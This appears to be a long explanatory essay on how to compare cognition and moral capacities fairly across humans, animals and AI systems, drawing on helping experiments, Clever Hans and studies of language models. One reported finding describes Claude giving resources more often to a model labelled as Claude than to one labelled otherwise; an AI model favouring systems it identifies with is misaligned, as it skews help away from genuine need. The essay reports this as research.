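# Comparing cognitive and moral capacities across humans, animals and artificial systems

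## What is being compared, and between which kinds of subject

Comparative cognition is the study of how different species take in, store and use information. Researchers test apes, crows, bees and cuttlefish for abilities such as memory, planning and understanding other minds. In recent years, some of these researchers, along with psychologists and computer scientists, have given artificial intelligence (AI) systems similar tests and concluded that a system has or lacks some ability, value or motive found in humans. Their claims vary widely in kind. The subjects also differ greatly in how they came about and in how far an experimenter can question, train or inspect them.

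### One behaviour and four claims

Helping is a good example because experimenters have looked for it in toddlers, chimpanzees and chatbots. In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) tested 36 children aged 18 months and 36 chimpanzees. Each subject watched one adult take an object (a pen for the children, a stick for the apes) from another, unfamiliar adult and put it where the subject could reach it but its owner could not. The owner reached for the object in front of half of the subjects and only looked at it in front of the rest. Half of the subjects were also rewarded for handing it over, with a toy cube or a piece of banana. Both children and chimpanzees helped more often when the owner reached, and the reward made no difference to either. Among the 18 children and 18 chimpanzees who saw the owner reach, 16 children and 12 chimpanzees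 helped at least once.

The chatbots are language models, neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to act as an assistant. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) reports an experiment on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, the company where the researchers work or hold fellowships. They gave Claude a task and a message from another AI agent that was struggling. Claude could continue its task or drop it to help. The researchers wrote the message at five levels of distress. Claude stayed with its own work when the distress was moderate or lower, but was very likely to help at the higher levels.

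One may conclude from this that the behaviour is alike, in that each subject helps another that shows a need. Counting acts under matched conditions is enough to support that claim, although even here the match is rough. The children gave 77% of their help in the first half-minute, before the adult had called them by name or looked back and forth between them and the object. The chimpanzees gave only 47% of theirs in that time, but the rooms differed, and the apes sometimes went off climbing first.

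Saying that the capacity is alike is a stronger claim, because a capacity is a general ability that shows itself across many tasks, and one task cannot establish it. Warneken and colleagues therefore built another task, in which a chimpanzee could release a chain to let an unrelated chimpanzee through a door to food. Eight of nine helped on several trials, and seven of the eight released the chain more often when the partner needed that door than when the food lay elsewhere. Cassel and colleagues tested five models in seven settings, and their results were less consistent. Grok 4.3, a model from xAI, gave up its places in a shared computing queue most readily of the five, but it never comforted a peer that was stuck on a proof. It is doubtful that scores like these reflect a single capacity.

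Another claim is that the same kind of mechanism produces the help in each case. Behaviour alone seldom settles this. Chimpanzees may help out of something like empathy, or in expectation of a later favour, and Warneken and colleagues leave the question open. In *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009) gave each of two neighbouring chimpanzees the tool that the other needed. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* reports that the apes helped more when the partner begged, whereas toddlers in the pen experiment helped with fewer cues. The chatbot's help has more possible explanations. Cassel and colleagues say they have no strong evidence that concern for the other agent caused it; an aversion to distressed-sounding text, imitation of human norms or a general habit of helpfulness could also explain it. In another of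 their settings, Claude gave resources to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 51% of cases when that model was labelled Claude Opus 4.8, but to Opus 4.8 in only 15% when that model was labelled GPT-5.5. A simple response to the partner's need would not produce this gap.

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, divide 100 units of money between itself and a stranger. The model gave away 46.4% on average, while people in such games give about 28%. The researchers then found patterns of internal activity that differed between generous and selfish play. When they told the model to be generous but replaced one group of these patterns with the values from selfish play, giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same to a random set of equal size changed giving by 0.6 points. This is good causal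 evidence of a mechanism, since the experimenters changed the suspected cause and observed the effect, but it concerns only one model. Claiming that the mechanism is like a person's would require a comparable account of the person and a comparison of the two.

The most ambitious claim is that a capacity has the same origin in both subjects. Warneken and colleagues make this claim about children and chimpanzees, suggesting that the roots of human altruism go back at least to the last common ancestor of the two species. Such a claim needs evidence about history as well as about present subjects. The review *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* reports that infants in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru help unasked from their second year, which is consistent with an inherited tendency but does not prove one. The longitudinal study *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* notes that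 rewarding toddlers undermines their helping, but also that current theorists think early social experience contributes to that helping.

### Analogy and homology

Biologists call a similarity between species an *analogy* if it serves the same function but evolved separately, and a *homology* if the species inherited it from a common ancestor. The wings of birds, bats and insects are analogous as wings, since all are used for flight, but a bat's wing consists of lengthened digits and an insect's is an outgrowth of its external skeleton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives tool use in humans and chimpanzees, whose common ancestor lived 6 to 8 million years ago, as an example of homology. As a possible analogy, it describes how Western scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and when, and how cuttlefish seem to keep track of their meals in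 the same way, although their lineages split more than 550 million years ago.

The philosopher Paul Griffiths argues that analogy is harder to establish than homology. Researchers must show that both species faced the same problem and that the trait solved it, but for complex mental traits they rarely know enough about the constraints the species' ancestors faced. Homology can also support a claim about mechanism, because two species that inherited a behaviour from a common ancestor may well have inherited some of the mechanism behind it. The four claims are therefore ordered by evidential support, not logical implication, since a shared mechanism does not imply a shared origin and related species can diverge.

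A chatbot's helpfulness seems best described as copying. The model learnt from text by people who help one another, and a company then trained it to be helpful. It shares no ancestor with any living thing, and its helpfulness is not a clean case of analogy either, because it did not arise separately. Blue tits, which began opening milk bottles in the early twentieth century, offer a rough parallel. Some birds learnt how to open the bottles by watching others, while some learnt from other birds only that bottles hold food. The behaviour spread both ways, and an observer could not have told from an opened bottle how the bird had learnt.

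### The subjects

Adult humans are the product of evolution, a childhood among other people and usually some schooling. Experimenters can instruct adults, pay them and ask them afterwards why they acted as they did. Adults are also the standard against which researchers compare all other subjects, which is risky. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that people overestimate their own abilities and then hold animals to that inflated standard.

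Infants who do not yet speak share adults' evolutionary history but have had almost no schooling. They cannot follow instructions, so experimenters stage an event and record where the infant looks, what it reaches for, or whether it hands over a pen. Older children can follow instructions and answer questions, so experimenters can often give them the same tasks they give adults or machines.

Animals differ by species and by individual experience. A captive chimpanzee gets regular meals and handles human objects all its life, and captive apes pick up skills that wild apes lack, such as pointing. Experimenters cannot tell an animal what to do, so they have to train or tempt it, generally with food, and past rewards may then explain its behavior. The chimpanzees in the stick experiment therefore met people who had never fed or trained them.

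A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time in a given situation. Its designers choose its reward and its environment, which is often simulated, and can record its entire history. Tests designed for animals suit it well because they require no language. The Animal-AI Testbed, a collection of 300 such tests released in 2019, covers abilities including tool use, delayed gratification and judging quantities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, AI agents in 2022 did about as well as children aged six to ten on the testbed's basic navigation tasks, but worse at finding hidden objects and taking detours.

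A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Developers then train it further on chosen examples of good answers and by rewarding some outputs over others. Its behaviour also depends on the prompt, the text it receives during the test, and changing a single word of the prompt can in effect produce a different subject. Llama gave away 49.1% of the money when Zhang and colleagues described it as generous and 22.1% when they described it as selfish. A finding therefore applies to a model under a particular prompt, and researchers have to test whether it holds under others. They also have access to a model that they don't have to an infant or an ape. They can repeat a test thousands of times without the model remembering earlier runs, alter its internal activity, and read the probabilities of answers it did not give. These probabilities can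 matter a great deal because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a model without the further training may be unable to answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format, yet assign the same probabilities to the answers as a subject able to reason about false beliefs would.

### Why speech misleads

Speech makes people easier to study. A woman who says she helped because she felt sorry may be wrong about her motive, but she has feelings and learnt the words for them partly by having them. Descartes went further and held that the apt use of words in all kinds of circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of thought. Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with a test in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Anthropomorphism in the age of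 Large Language Models* that until recently machines could not sustain such an exchange, so the link between talk and thought went largely untested.

Human writing is full of sentences about pity, pain and good intentions. A language model learns to continue human writing, so it will produce such sentences whether or not anything in it corresponds to them. This makes its words hard to use as evidence of mental states. Freire and colleagues call the impression that the model has these states "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

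A model's denials of sentience are no more reliable than its claims of it, since developers can train for either. But researchers can compare what a model says with its internal activity. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked open models of many sizes more than a hundred questions about consciousness. The models consistently denied being sentient, and classifiers trained to detect beliefs from internal activity gave no clear sign that the denials were untruthful. This is evidence about whether a model's statements match what it internally treats as true. Whether the model is sentient is a separate question, which Kaiser and Enderby think has no empirical answer.

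### Words for ability and words for motive

A *capacity* is an ability, such as keeping track of an object after it disappears from view. *Performance* is what a subject does on a given test, such as whether a dog goes to the right container. *Competence* is the underlying capacity, which a test may fail to reveal or may appear to reveal when the subject lacks it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate both possibilities with students: a cheat performs well without competence, and an anxious student who knows the material performs badly. For machines, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, without mentioning knowledge.

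*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the general capacity its makers say it measures. GSM8K, a well-known set of school word problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It has construct validity to the extent that good scores are evidence of such reasoning and not, for example, of having met the problems before. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles presenting them offered any evidence about construct validity.

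Writers on AI often use *preference*, *value* and *motive* interchangeably. A *preference* is a disposition to choose one option over another that holds across wordings and occasions, as when a child picks the blue cup today and next week, however one phrases the question. A *value* is broader than a preference because it is a standard for ranking conduct or outcomes in many different choices. Someone who values fairness will split money evenly and will also object when a third person gets too little. A *motive* explains a particular act. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) sets out an account, which goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude and a belief that together cause the act. The toddler wants the adult to have the pen, believes that handing it over will achieve this, and for that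 reason hands it over.

A *drive* is an internal state that pushes behaviour towards meeting a need and weakens when the need is met. Hunger, the standard example, is part of homeostasis, the body's way of keeping its internal conditions near the values it needs. Drives can also lead to helping. The preprint *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026) describes a simple artificial agent that regulates its own internal variables. The agent did not help a partner when it only had information about the partner's need, but it did help once the experimenter had built that need into the agent's own regulation. The result shows that a helpful act may require only a simple mechanism, though it does not show that toddlers work the same way.

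### Moral agents, moral patients and moral competence

A *moral agent* is someone whom others can hold responsible. A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes such a being as mattering morally for its own sake. A toddler is a patient but not yet, or not fully, an agent. Most people would put chimpanzees in the same position. In 2013, lawyers petitioned a New York court on behalf of Tommy, a chimpanzee living alone in a shed, and used evidence about chimpanzee cognition to argue that solitary confinement harmed him.

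Both labels are disputed for AI systems. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that accountability exists to maintain or improve society and that, on this view, only humans should count as moral agents. No test result could directly overturn this argument, because it concerns whom it is useful to hold accountable.

*Moral competence* is easier to test experimentally. The *Nature* paper *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* defines it as the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs on the basis of morally relevant considerations, and contrasts it with *moral performance*, which requires only that the outputs be appropriate. A chatbot that advises a doctor not to deceive a patient shows moral performance. It also shows competence if the advice depends on what the deception would do to the patient, and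 would change if the relevant facts changed. A system might be morally competent in this sense even if it cannot be blamed or harmed.

### The cognition thesis

Comparisons across humans, animals and artificial systems rest on an assumption that Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, call the *cognition thesis*, which holds that cognition can arise in many systems of different structure, provided that their parts are suitably arranged. They see the history of their field as a gradual extension of this thesis, in which computers would be the next step. Researchers looked for cognition first in primates, birds and dolphins, later in bees, ants and octopuses, and more recently in plants, bacteria and slime moulds, which have no neurons.

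The thesis that a suitable arrangement is enough for cognition does not establish that any particular computer has one. Cognitive science has to find out which arrangements are suitable. Whether computers qualify also depends on how cognition is defined. If the word means information-processing, they qualify at once and the thesis adds little. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth, however, describes cognition as the means by which *animals* acquire, process, store and act on information, which, taken literally, excludes computers.

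Every earlier extension also covered only living things. Some scientists think this matters, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth has argued that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism. But a system might remember and plan without consciousness. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues more narrowly that current models lack a body, lasting learning from experience and a stable internal state, all of which human-like understanding would require. It also credits them with real but bounded functional understanding, including the ability to generalise systematically and to reason in several steps. Engineers may remove some of the deficits it lists.

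The most important doubt in practice is about the experiments. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still dispute the validity of the tests and the strength of the data, much as they did over animals in the early twentieth century, when Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, turned out to be following his owner's unconscious cues. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026), a preprint from a company in the field, proposes measuring the stable regularities in a system's behaviour without first deciding whether it has a psychology. This is a reasonable start, and it is enough for claims about behaviour. Anyone claiming a capacity or a mechanism also has to say what the regularities are evidence of, which depends largely on how fair the test was.

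## Setting up a fair test

A fair test gives each subject a comparable chance to show the capacity under study, if the subject has it. Experimenters make most of the decisions that affect fairness before they collect any data. They state the claim, choose a reference group, choose a task, match the testing conditions across subjects, and fix the analysis, in that order, because each decision narrows the next. For instance, they need to know what they are claiming about adults before they can decide which adults to recruit.

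### Stating the claim and what would refute it

In 1882 the naturalist George Romanes described a cat that opened a door by hanging from the handle with one forepaw, pressing the latch with the other and pushing at the doorpost with her hind legs. Voudouris, in a blog post on testing AI, lists several explanations, each with its own prediction. If the cat understood the latch, she could probably open a slightly different door. If she was imitating people, she must have watched someone do it. If she had learnt by trial and error, she would probably fail to open a door with a new design. If she had come to associate the action with the door's colour, she might fail once the door was repainted. An experimenter who thinks the cat understands latches can therefore write down beforehand which doors she should open, and which failures would count against the claim.

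A claim about a capacity also needs more than a score. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, illustrates this with mazes. Adding easy mazes to a test raises the percentage that a system solves, but not the size of the largest maze it solves reliably. Size is therefore the better guide to how the system will do elsewhere. But to use a measure like this, the tester has to know what makes an item hard, which is much less obvious for reasoning or empathy than for mazes. A percentage is easier to obtain and may be enough to rank two systems.

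Some claims are worded so that no result could refute them. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns against asking whether a machine shows "real" or "genuine" learning. He cites critics who accept that a system has really learnt something only if it can justify what it learnt from formal definitions, as a student does in a mathematical proof. By that standard, children do not really learn to walk. Critics can also raise the standard each time a machine meets it. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest asking which situations a model reasons well in, and what those situations have in common, instead of whether it can reason logically.

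### Choosing the reference group

Calling performance "human-level" means little without specifying which humans. Adults are easy to recruit and instruct, but their scores reflect years of schooling. Children are better for studying how an ability develops, though young children may fail because they cannot use a keyboard. Infants and animals are the right group for testing claims that an ability does not need language.

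Whichever group they choose, experimenters should test it rather than guess its score. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, give two reasons for this. Children do not reliably bend a wire into a hook without prompting until they are eight to ten, even though the task looks simple. Adults sometimes avoid a trap on the top of a tube, where it could not catch anything, despite knowing that things do not fall upwards.

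Buckner uses the term *anthropofabulation* for holding nonhumans to an inflated human standard. It leads people to overlook the help that human subjects get. He notes that in some comparisons, children sat on a caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas. He thinks critics of neural networks make the same mistake, for instance when they object that networks need far more examples than people do. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, trained on more than 100 million games against itself, while Lee cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life.

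Buckner replies that common sense undercounts human examples. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes takes in at least 6,000 images, though common sense counts one example. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, and he puts the fair count at tens of thousands. In support, he notes that networks learn more from successive video frames than from single pictures. The argument is less convincing for Go, where the gap is two thousand to one and each of AlphaGo's games also contained many positions. Buckner concludes only that the usual criticisms fail to prove a fundamental difference between human and machine learning, and he does not claim to have proved a similarity.

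### Choosing a task that each subject can perceive and answer

Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well on people. The dog would score zero, at least partly because it cannot read, so the score would not measure its intelligence. The experimenter has to decide whether to give every subject the same materials or adapt them to each.

When all subjects use identical materials, the materials cannot explain a difference in scores. AIhub's *Exploring exploration comparing children with RL agents in unified environments* (2020) describes a setup in which children and reinforcement-learning agents explore the same simulated environment. Researchers can then compare the subjects' routes and errors as well as their success.

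The same picture on a screen can give different subjects different input. A person sees sharply only at the centre of gaze, while a machine may receive the whole image at full resolution. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, therefore argues for "species-fair" comparisons, which allow for limits that keep a subject from showing what it knows. He takes the idea from research on infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface, so their poor motor control had hidden what they knew. He describes three ways of doing this for machines.

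Experimenters can give the machine a human limitation. Adversarial images are pictures altered to make a machine misclassify them, usually in ways people cannot see. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for alterations that still fooled them. The alterations that made these networks call a cat a dog looked doglike, and people who saw the altered picture briefly also called it a dog.

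Researchers can make a comparison fairer by giving people the same limitation as the machine. Some image-recognition networks confidently label a meaningless-looking pattern "crossword puzzle", but their answers are limited to a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from a short list of those labels, their choices agreed with the network's more often than chance.

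Researchers can also give each subject its own version of the task, as psychologists do when they reward children with stickers and adults with money. Ullman and colleagues found that people's accuracy at recognising objects in cropped pictures drops sharply below a critical crop size, whereas the accuracy of networks declined gradually. But they had chosen the crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose new crops by testing networks, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply too.

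This flexibility is risky because an experimenter who keeps adjusting a test may create the similarity he or she hoped to find. An allowance should remove an obstacle to showing a capacity without supplying the capacity itself. Firestone concedes that needing different crops is itself a difference between people and networks, though he considers it a minor one. Another of his examples is more doubtful. Many networks classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture did not indicate what the object was, and these networks relied on shape, as people do. This shows that such networks can learn to use shape, but not that the original networks had this ability and failed to express it.

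Some differences remain even after allowances are made. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two abstract shapes were the same, which people find trivial, and all nine scored at or near chance. Neither eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers explains the gap, so Firestone accepts it as a real limit of those networks, which are now more than six years old. Identical materials are best for comparing performance on a particular task, but adapted materials are usually better for supporting claims about a capacity, provided the experimenter justifies each change before seeing the results.

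### Matching instructions, practice and feedback

Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher who has compared people with language models on sentences containing nested clauses, points out that experimenters often give people training and examples that they don't give to models. A volunteer typically reads instructions, tries some practice items and learns which answers were right. The model may get only the question, so if the volunteer does better, practice alone could explain the difference.

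One way to make the comparison fairer is to put the same instructions, worked examples and feedback that people receive into the model's prompt. But the examples may reveal a pattern in the answers that lets the model succeed without having the capacity being tested. It is safest to test both people and models with and without the examples, and to report all four results.

Experimenters cannot fully match subjects on what they learnt before the experiment. People can learn an unfamiliar written character from a single example, and critics discount similar feats by neural networks because the networks had extensive training beforehand. Buckner replies that the people had also spent years reading and writing, and nobody knows how much of that practice the task requires. Experimenters can get around such differences by comparing each subject with itself. Rane and colleagues give the example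 of Pavlov's dogs, some of which may salivate more than others. An experimenter can play each dog two tones, feed it after only one of them, and measure what it has learnt by comparing how much it salivates at each tone. Similarly, an experimenter can measure how much a child's or a model's answers change when a crucial fact changes.

Comparing the best of a model's thousand runs with a child's only run would be unfair. Repeated runs of one model also can't replace a group of subjects, because they all come from a single individual. For this reason, *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), which compares language models with children and other AI agents, shows error bars for the children and the agents but not for the models.

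### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before looking at the data, experimenters should write down which subjects they will exclude, what counts as a pass, which groups they will compare and which statistical tests they will use. If they decide afterwards, they may unintentionally make choices that favour their claim. In one of the Animal-AI tests, for example, an agent passes only if it collects all six pieces of food from a six-armed maze within the time limit. Lowering the pass mark to five after seeing the scores would change what a pass means.

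Researchers may want to leave some of the analysis open, because no plan anticipates everything worth finding. Voudouris and colleagues first tested their hypotheses and then explored the data with programs that sort subjects into groups by their scores. One method grouped an AI agent called "ironbar" with the children, while another grouped it with the other agents and four of the children. Someone who had tried only the first method might have reported that the agent played like a child. Exploratory results are useful as long as researchers label them as exploratory and check them on new data.

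### Transitive inference in GPT-4o

Rane and colleagues draw five principles from research on animals. Experimenters should:

- design control conditions as if they were trying to prove themselves wrong
- check that success survives a change of materials
- examine the kinds of failure as well as the number
- keep claims about behaviour apart from claims about mechanism
- adapt the test to the subject, while noting its limits

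Changing the materials can be as simple as adding more. Pigeons that had to pick a matching picture memorised the answers when the set was small, at 24 pictures for instance, but followed a general rule when it grew to as many as 768. Biologists use the label "functional" to describe a behaviour without making a claim about the mechanism behind it. For example, they call it "functional" teaching when adult meerkats give young pups injured prey to practise on, because they do not know whether the adults have any idea what the pups know.

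Rane and colleagues applied these principles to transitive inference, the step from "A exceeds B" and "B exceeds C" to "A exceeds C". Researchers have tested children for this ability since at least 1911, and later tested animals from rats to wasps. Asking a language model to explain transitive inference would prove little, because its training data contains many explanations. Rane and colleagues instead told OpenAI's GPT-4o how the six neighbouring pairs in a chain of seven items compared, and then asked it about every possible pair. They varied the items and wrote the relation either as "bigger than" or as the sign ">".

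For the last task they removed the relation altogether. GPT-4o saw two unrelated words at a time, chose one and learnt whether it was correct. The first word of the hidden chain always beat the second, the second always beat the third, and so on. After ten rounds with each of the six pairs, the researchers tested new pairs such as the second word and the sixth. They left out the two ends of the chain because the first word had always been correct and the last always wrong, so a subject could have got those pairs right without any inference. These are the accuracies given in the manuscript of *Position* that the researchers sent for review:

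| What GPT-4o had to compare | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Items in a simple query, such as A and C | 100% |
| Animals, listed in their true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animals, listed in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Words whose order it could learn only from feedback | 40% (chance is 50%) |

The researchers conclude that GPT-4o lacks a general ability to make transitive inferences. Its success did depend on the wording and the items, but two of the conditions allow other explanations. When the animals were reversed, GPT-4o had to accept false premises, such as a mouse being bigger than an elephant, and people might make mistakes there too. In the last task, it could answer every training question by memorising six pairs, each of which it learnt within three to five trials, so it may never have attempted to infer an order. The score of 40% is good evidence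 that GPT-4o did not infer one unprompted, but weaker evidence that it was unable to.

The pattern of errors is a better basis for comparison with animals than the total scores. When the relation was stated, GPT-4o did better on items further apart in the chain, and people, pigeons and macaques show the same effect. But Rane and colleagues tested no people or animals, so their results don't show how either would have scored on the same 60 training trials. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since. Applying the conclusion to a current model would require repeating the experiment, which would cost little.

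### Children and learning agents in the Animal-AI Environment

The Animal-AI Testbed consists of 300 tests in a simulated arena, the Animal-AI Environment, which has walls, ramps, boxes, coloured "fruit" to collect and red zones to avoid. In a 2019 competition, developers could train their agents in the arena with its objects but did not see the tests beforehand. Voudouris and colleagues later selected 40 of the tests, four at random from each of ten difficulty levels, and had children aged six to ten play them as an online game.

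The researchers adapted the conditions for the children. The children watched a two-minute video of the rules and could repeat the practice rounds as often as they liked. They also had twice as long as the agents for each test, because five adults in a trial run had failed several tests within the agents' time limit. The researchers then excluded children and agents that had done badly on the four easiest tests, which removed 7 of the 59 children who had finished the game and 24 of the 54 agents with complete results.

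The remaining 52 children earned 61% of the available points on average, and the 30 agents earned 34%. The children scored significantly higher on every level except the first two, which involve collecting visible food and choosing the better reward. The two best agents, ironbar and "Trrrrr", scored about 49% each, at the 22nd percentile of the children. Both kept driving into a transparent barrier when they could see the reward behind it. Trrrrr got round a Y-shaped fence when it started outside and the fruit was inside, but failed when it started inside and the fruit was outside.

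The similarity on the first level is less informative than it looks, because the researchers had already removed the agents that failed there. The gap on the higher levels is more convincing, since several conditions favoured the agents. The children had to learn the controls and read their speed from a display, while the agents received their speed directly as numbers. This may be why the two best agents beat the average child on some tests in which the picture went dark at intervals. However, the children could learn from one test to the next, and nobody could check whether a parent was helping. Because the developers had not disclosed their training methods, the researchers do not extend their conclusion to all agents trained by reinforcement learning.

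Those agents are now seven years old. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* reports how language models did in the same environment in 2024. The models never scored higher than the ten best agents from the competition, and the children did better than the models on every level, although the ranges overlapped on four levels. People who think physical common sense needs a body would have expected this result, but it comes from 2024 models and may not hold for later ones.

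### Signs that a setup was unfair

The clearest warning that a test may be unfair is that a group fails at something its members can do elsewhere. Human infants can pull a reward towards themselves with a string at about 42 weeks, and gorillas at about 26. Yet the children in the Animal-AI game, who were at least six, did poorly on average at two tests modelled on this task. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that the hooks were too large for a player to see the whole scene at once, and the game had no action for pulling. The children's low scores are therefore due more to the game's design than to a poor understanding of hooks.

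Scores may also reflect something unrelated to the capacity being tested. The children's results fell into two loose groups that matched how often they played joystick games, and no age group did significantly better than another. If the test had measured an ability that develops between six and ten, scores should have varied with age rather than with joystick experience.

A test cannot show differences between subjects if nearly all of them score close to zero or close to perfect. On four levels of the Animal-AI tests, the language models of 2024 did about as well as the competition agents, but both groups did so badly that a real difference between them might not have shown up.

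Another check is to ask who else would fail by the same standard. Brain-Score rates machine-vision systems by how closely their behaviour and internal activity match those of humans. Firestone points out that a small child would almost certainly get a low mark for behaviour, despite having a human brain. Finally, a reader should look for what the researchers leave out. If they describe the volunteers' practice session in detail but do not print the model's prompt, nobody can tell whether the volunteers and the model took the same test.

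## Ruling out simpler explanations of success

A subject can pass a fair test without having the capacity it is meant to measure. As with Romanes's door-opening cat, the experimenter therefore lists rival explanations of the success and tests the subject in a condition where they predict different results. The standard example is the investigation of the horse Clever Hans.

### Clever Hans

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, who had taught him to answer questions by tapping a hoof, either to give a number or to pick an answer from a list. In this way Hans did sums, read clocks, recognised playing cards and named the composers of pieces of music. Sceptics suspected von Osten of passing him the answers, but Hans could also perform when von Osten was away.

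In 1904 the German board of education appointed a commission. According to Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020), its members included a veterinarian, a circus manager, a cavalry officer, several schoolteachers and the director of the Berlin zoo. Their report, which Pfungst's *Clever Hans* dates to 12 September, found no tricks.

That finding made fraud unlikely but left two possible explanations. Hans might be able to think, or he might be following signals that his questioners gave without knowing it. Oskar Pfungst, a young psychologist in the laboratory of the commission's head, tested these explanations. As The Hinternet's *Horse Sense* describes, he let Hans see the questioner in some trials and not in others. He also used questioners who did not know the answer. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, reports that Hans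 failed both when he could not see the questioner and when the questioner did not know the answer.

| Condition | Prediction if Hans calculates | Prediction if Hans follows the questioner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Osten is away and someone else asks | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| The questioner does not know the answer | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Hans cannot see the questioner's face | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |

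Sending von Osten away could not show which explanation was right, because both predict that Hans would still succeed. The more convincing of Pfungst's two changes was to use a questioner who did not know the answer. A horse that cannot see the questioner might fail because he is confused or upset, but when the questioner does not know the answer, almost nothing changes for the horse except the signal.

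Pfungst also found the signal that explained why Hans had succeeded so often. According to Center for Inquiry (2013), people stooped very slightly after asking a question, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the right number, they straightened up and he stopped. Pfungst tried to suppress his own movements, but Hans could still read him. On 9 December 1904, the commission announced that Hans could not reason and that von Osten had trained him unintentionally.

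### Morgan's canon

Ten years earlier, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had proposed that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain what it did. Amusing Planet calls this rule, known as Morgan's canon, a fundamental precept of comparative psychology. It favours the view that Hans watched people over the view that he did arithmetic, and it guards against reading human thoughts into animals.

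Morgan's canon assumes that researchers can rank faculties from lower to higher, but no single ranking fits every species and machine. A horse easily watches bodies but may be incapable of arithmetic, which a pocket calculator can do without being able to watch anything. Most people would find it harder to memorise ten thousand exam questions than to learn the method for solving them, but memorising may be easier for a language model. Researchers could instead measure simplicity by the number of steps, the amount of memory or the length of the explanation, but these measures can produce conflicting rankings.

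The canon also protects only against crediting a subject with a capacity it lacks, and a researcher who always prefers the lower faculty will sometimes deny a capacity the subject has. Pfungst found conditions in which the explanations predicted different results, so he did not have to rely on the canon. The canon is more useful as a reason to run such a test than as a way to choose an explanation without one.

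### Explanations of success in language models

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that AI researchers should test machines much as psychologists test babies and animals. She proposes six principles:

- be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in the subject
- doubt other people's hypotheses and your own, and run control experiments for the alternatives
- vary the test items to see whether success carries over
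- be curious about the mechanism behind the performance
- consider performance and competence separately
- analyse the types of failure, and treat negative results as worth having

Some of these principles overlap with those that Rane and colleagues drew from animal research. Mitchell thinks the principle about control experiments is perhaps the most important, and that AI researchers largely ignore it. Psychologists, by contrast, argued for years over whether babies reached for a helpful puppet because it had helped or only because they liked the bouncing in its scene.

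Language models can succeed in ways that Hans could not. One is *contamination*, where the training data contained the test items, so the model may be recalling an answer it would otherwise have had to work out. Testers can reduce this risk by writing new items or keeping the items secret.

Even when a test question is new, a model may piece together the answer from similar questions and answers in its training data, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls *approximate retrieval*. To test for this, experimenters have to keep the reasoning the same while making the material unfamiliar.

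Martha Lewis and Mitchell did this with letter puzzles, such as what "pqrs" should change to if "abc" changes to "abd". An earlier study had found that OpenAI's GPT-3 beat people or came close to them on four sets of analogy problems, including this kind. Lewis and Mitchell gave people and several GPT models the same puzzles with invented alphabets, in which some letters had changed places or symbols replaced letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. The human results show that the new alphabets did not make the puzzles much harder for someone who can reason by analogy, so the models' earlier success had depended partly on the ordinary alphabet.

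Another way to detect retrieval is to compare tasks that need the same reasoning but differ in how common their answers are. Mitchell cites a study in which GPT-4 made more errors when the correct output was text it was less likely to have seen in training. Someone who simply applied a method would have no reason to find the rarer answer harder.

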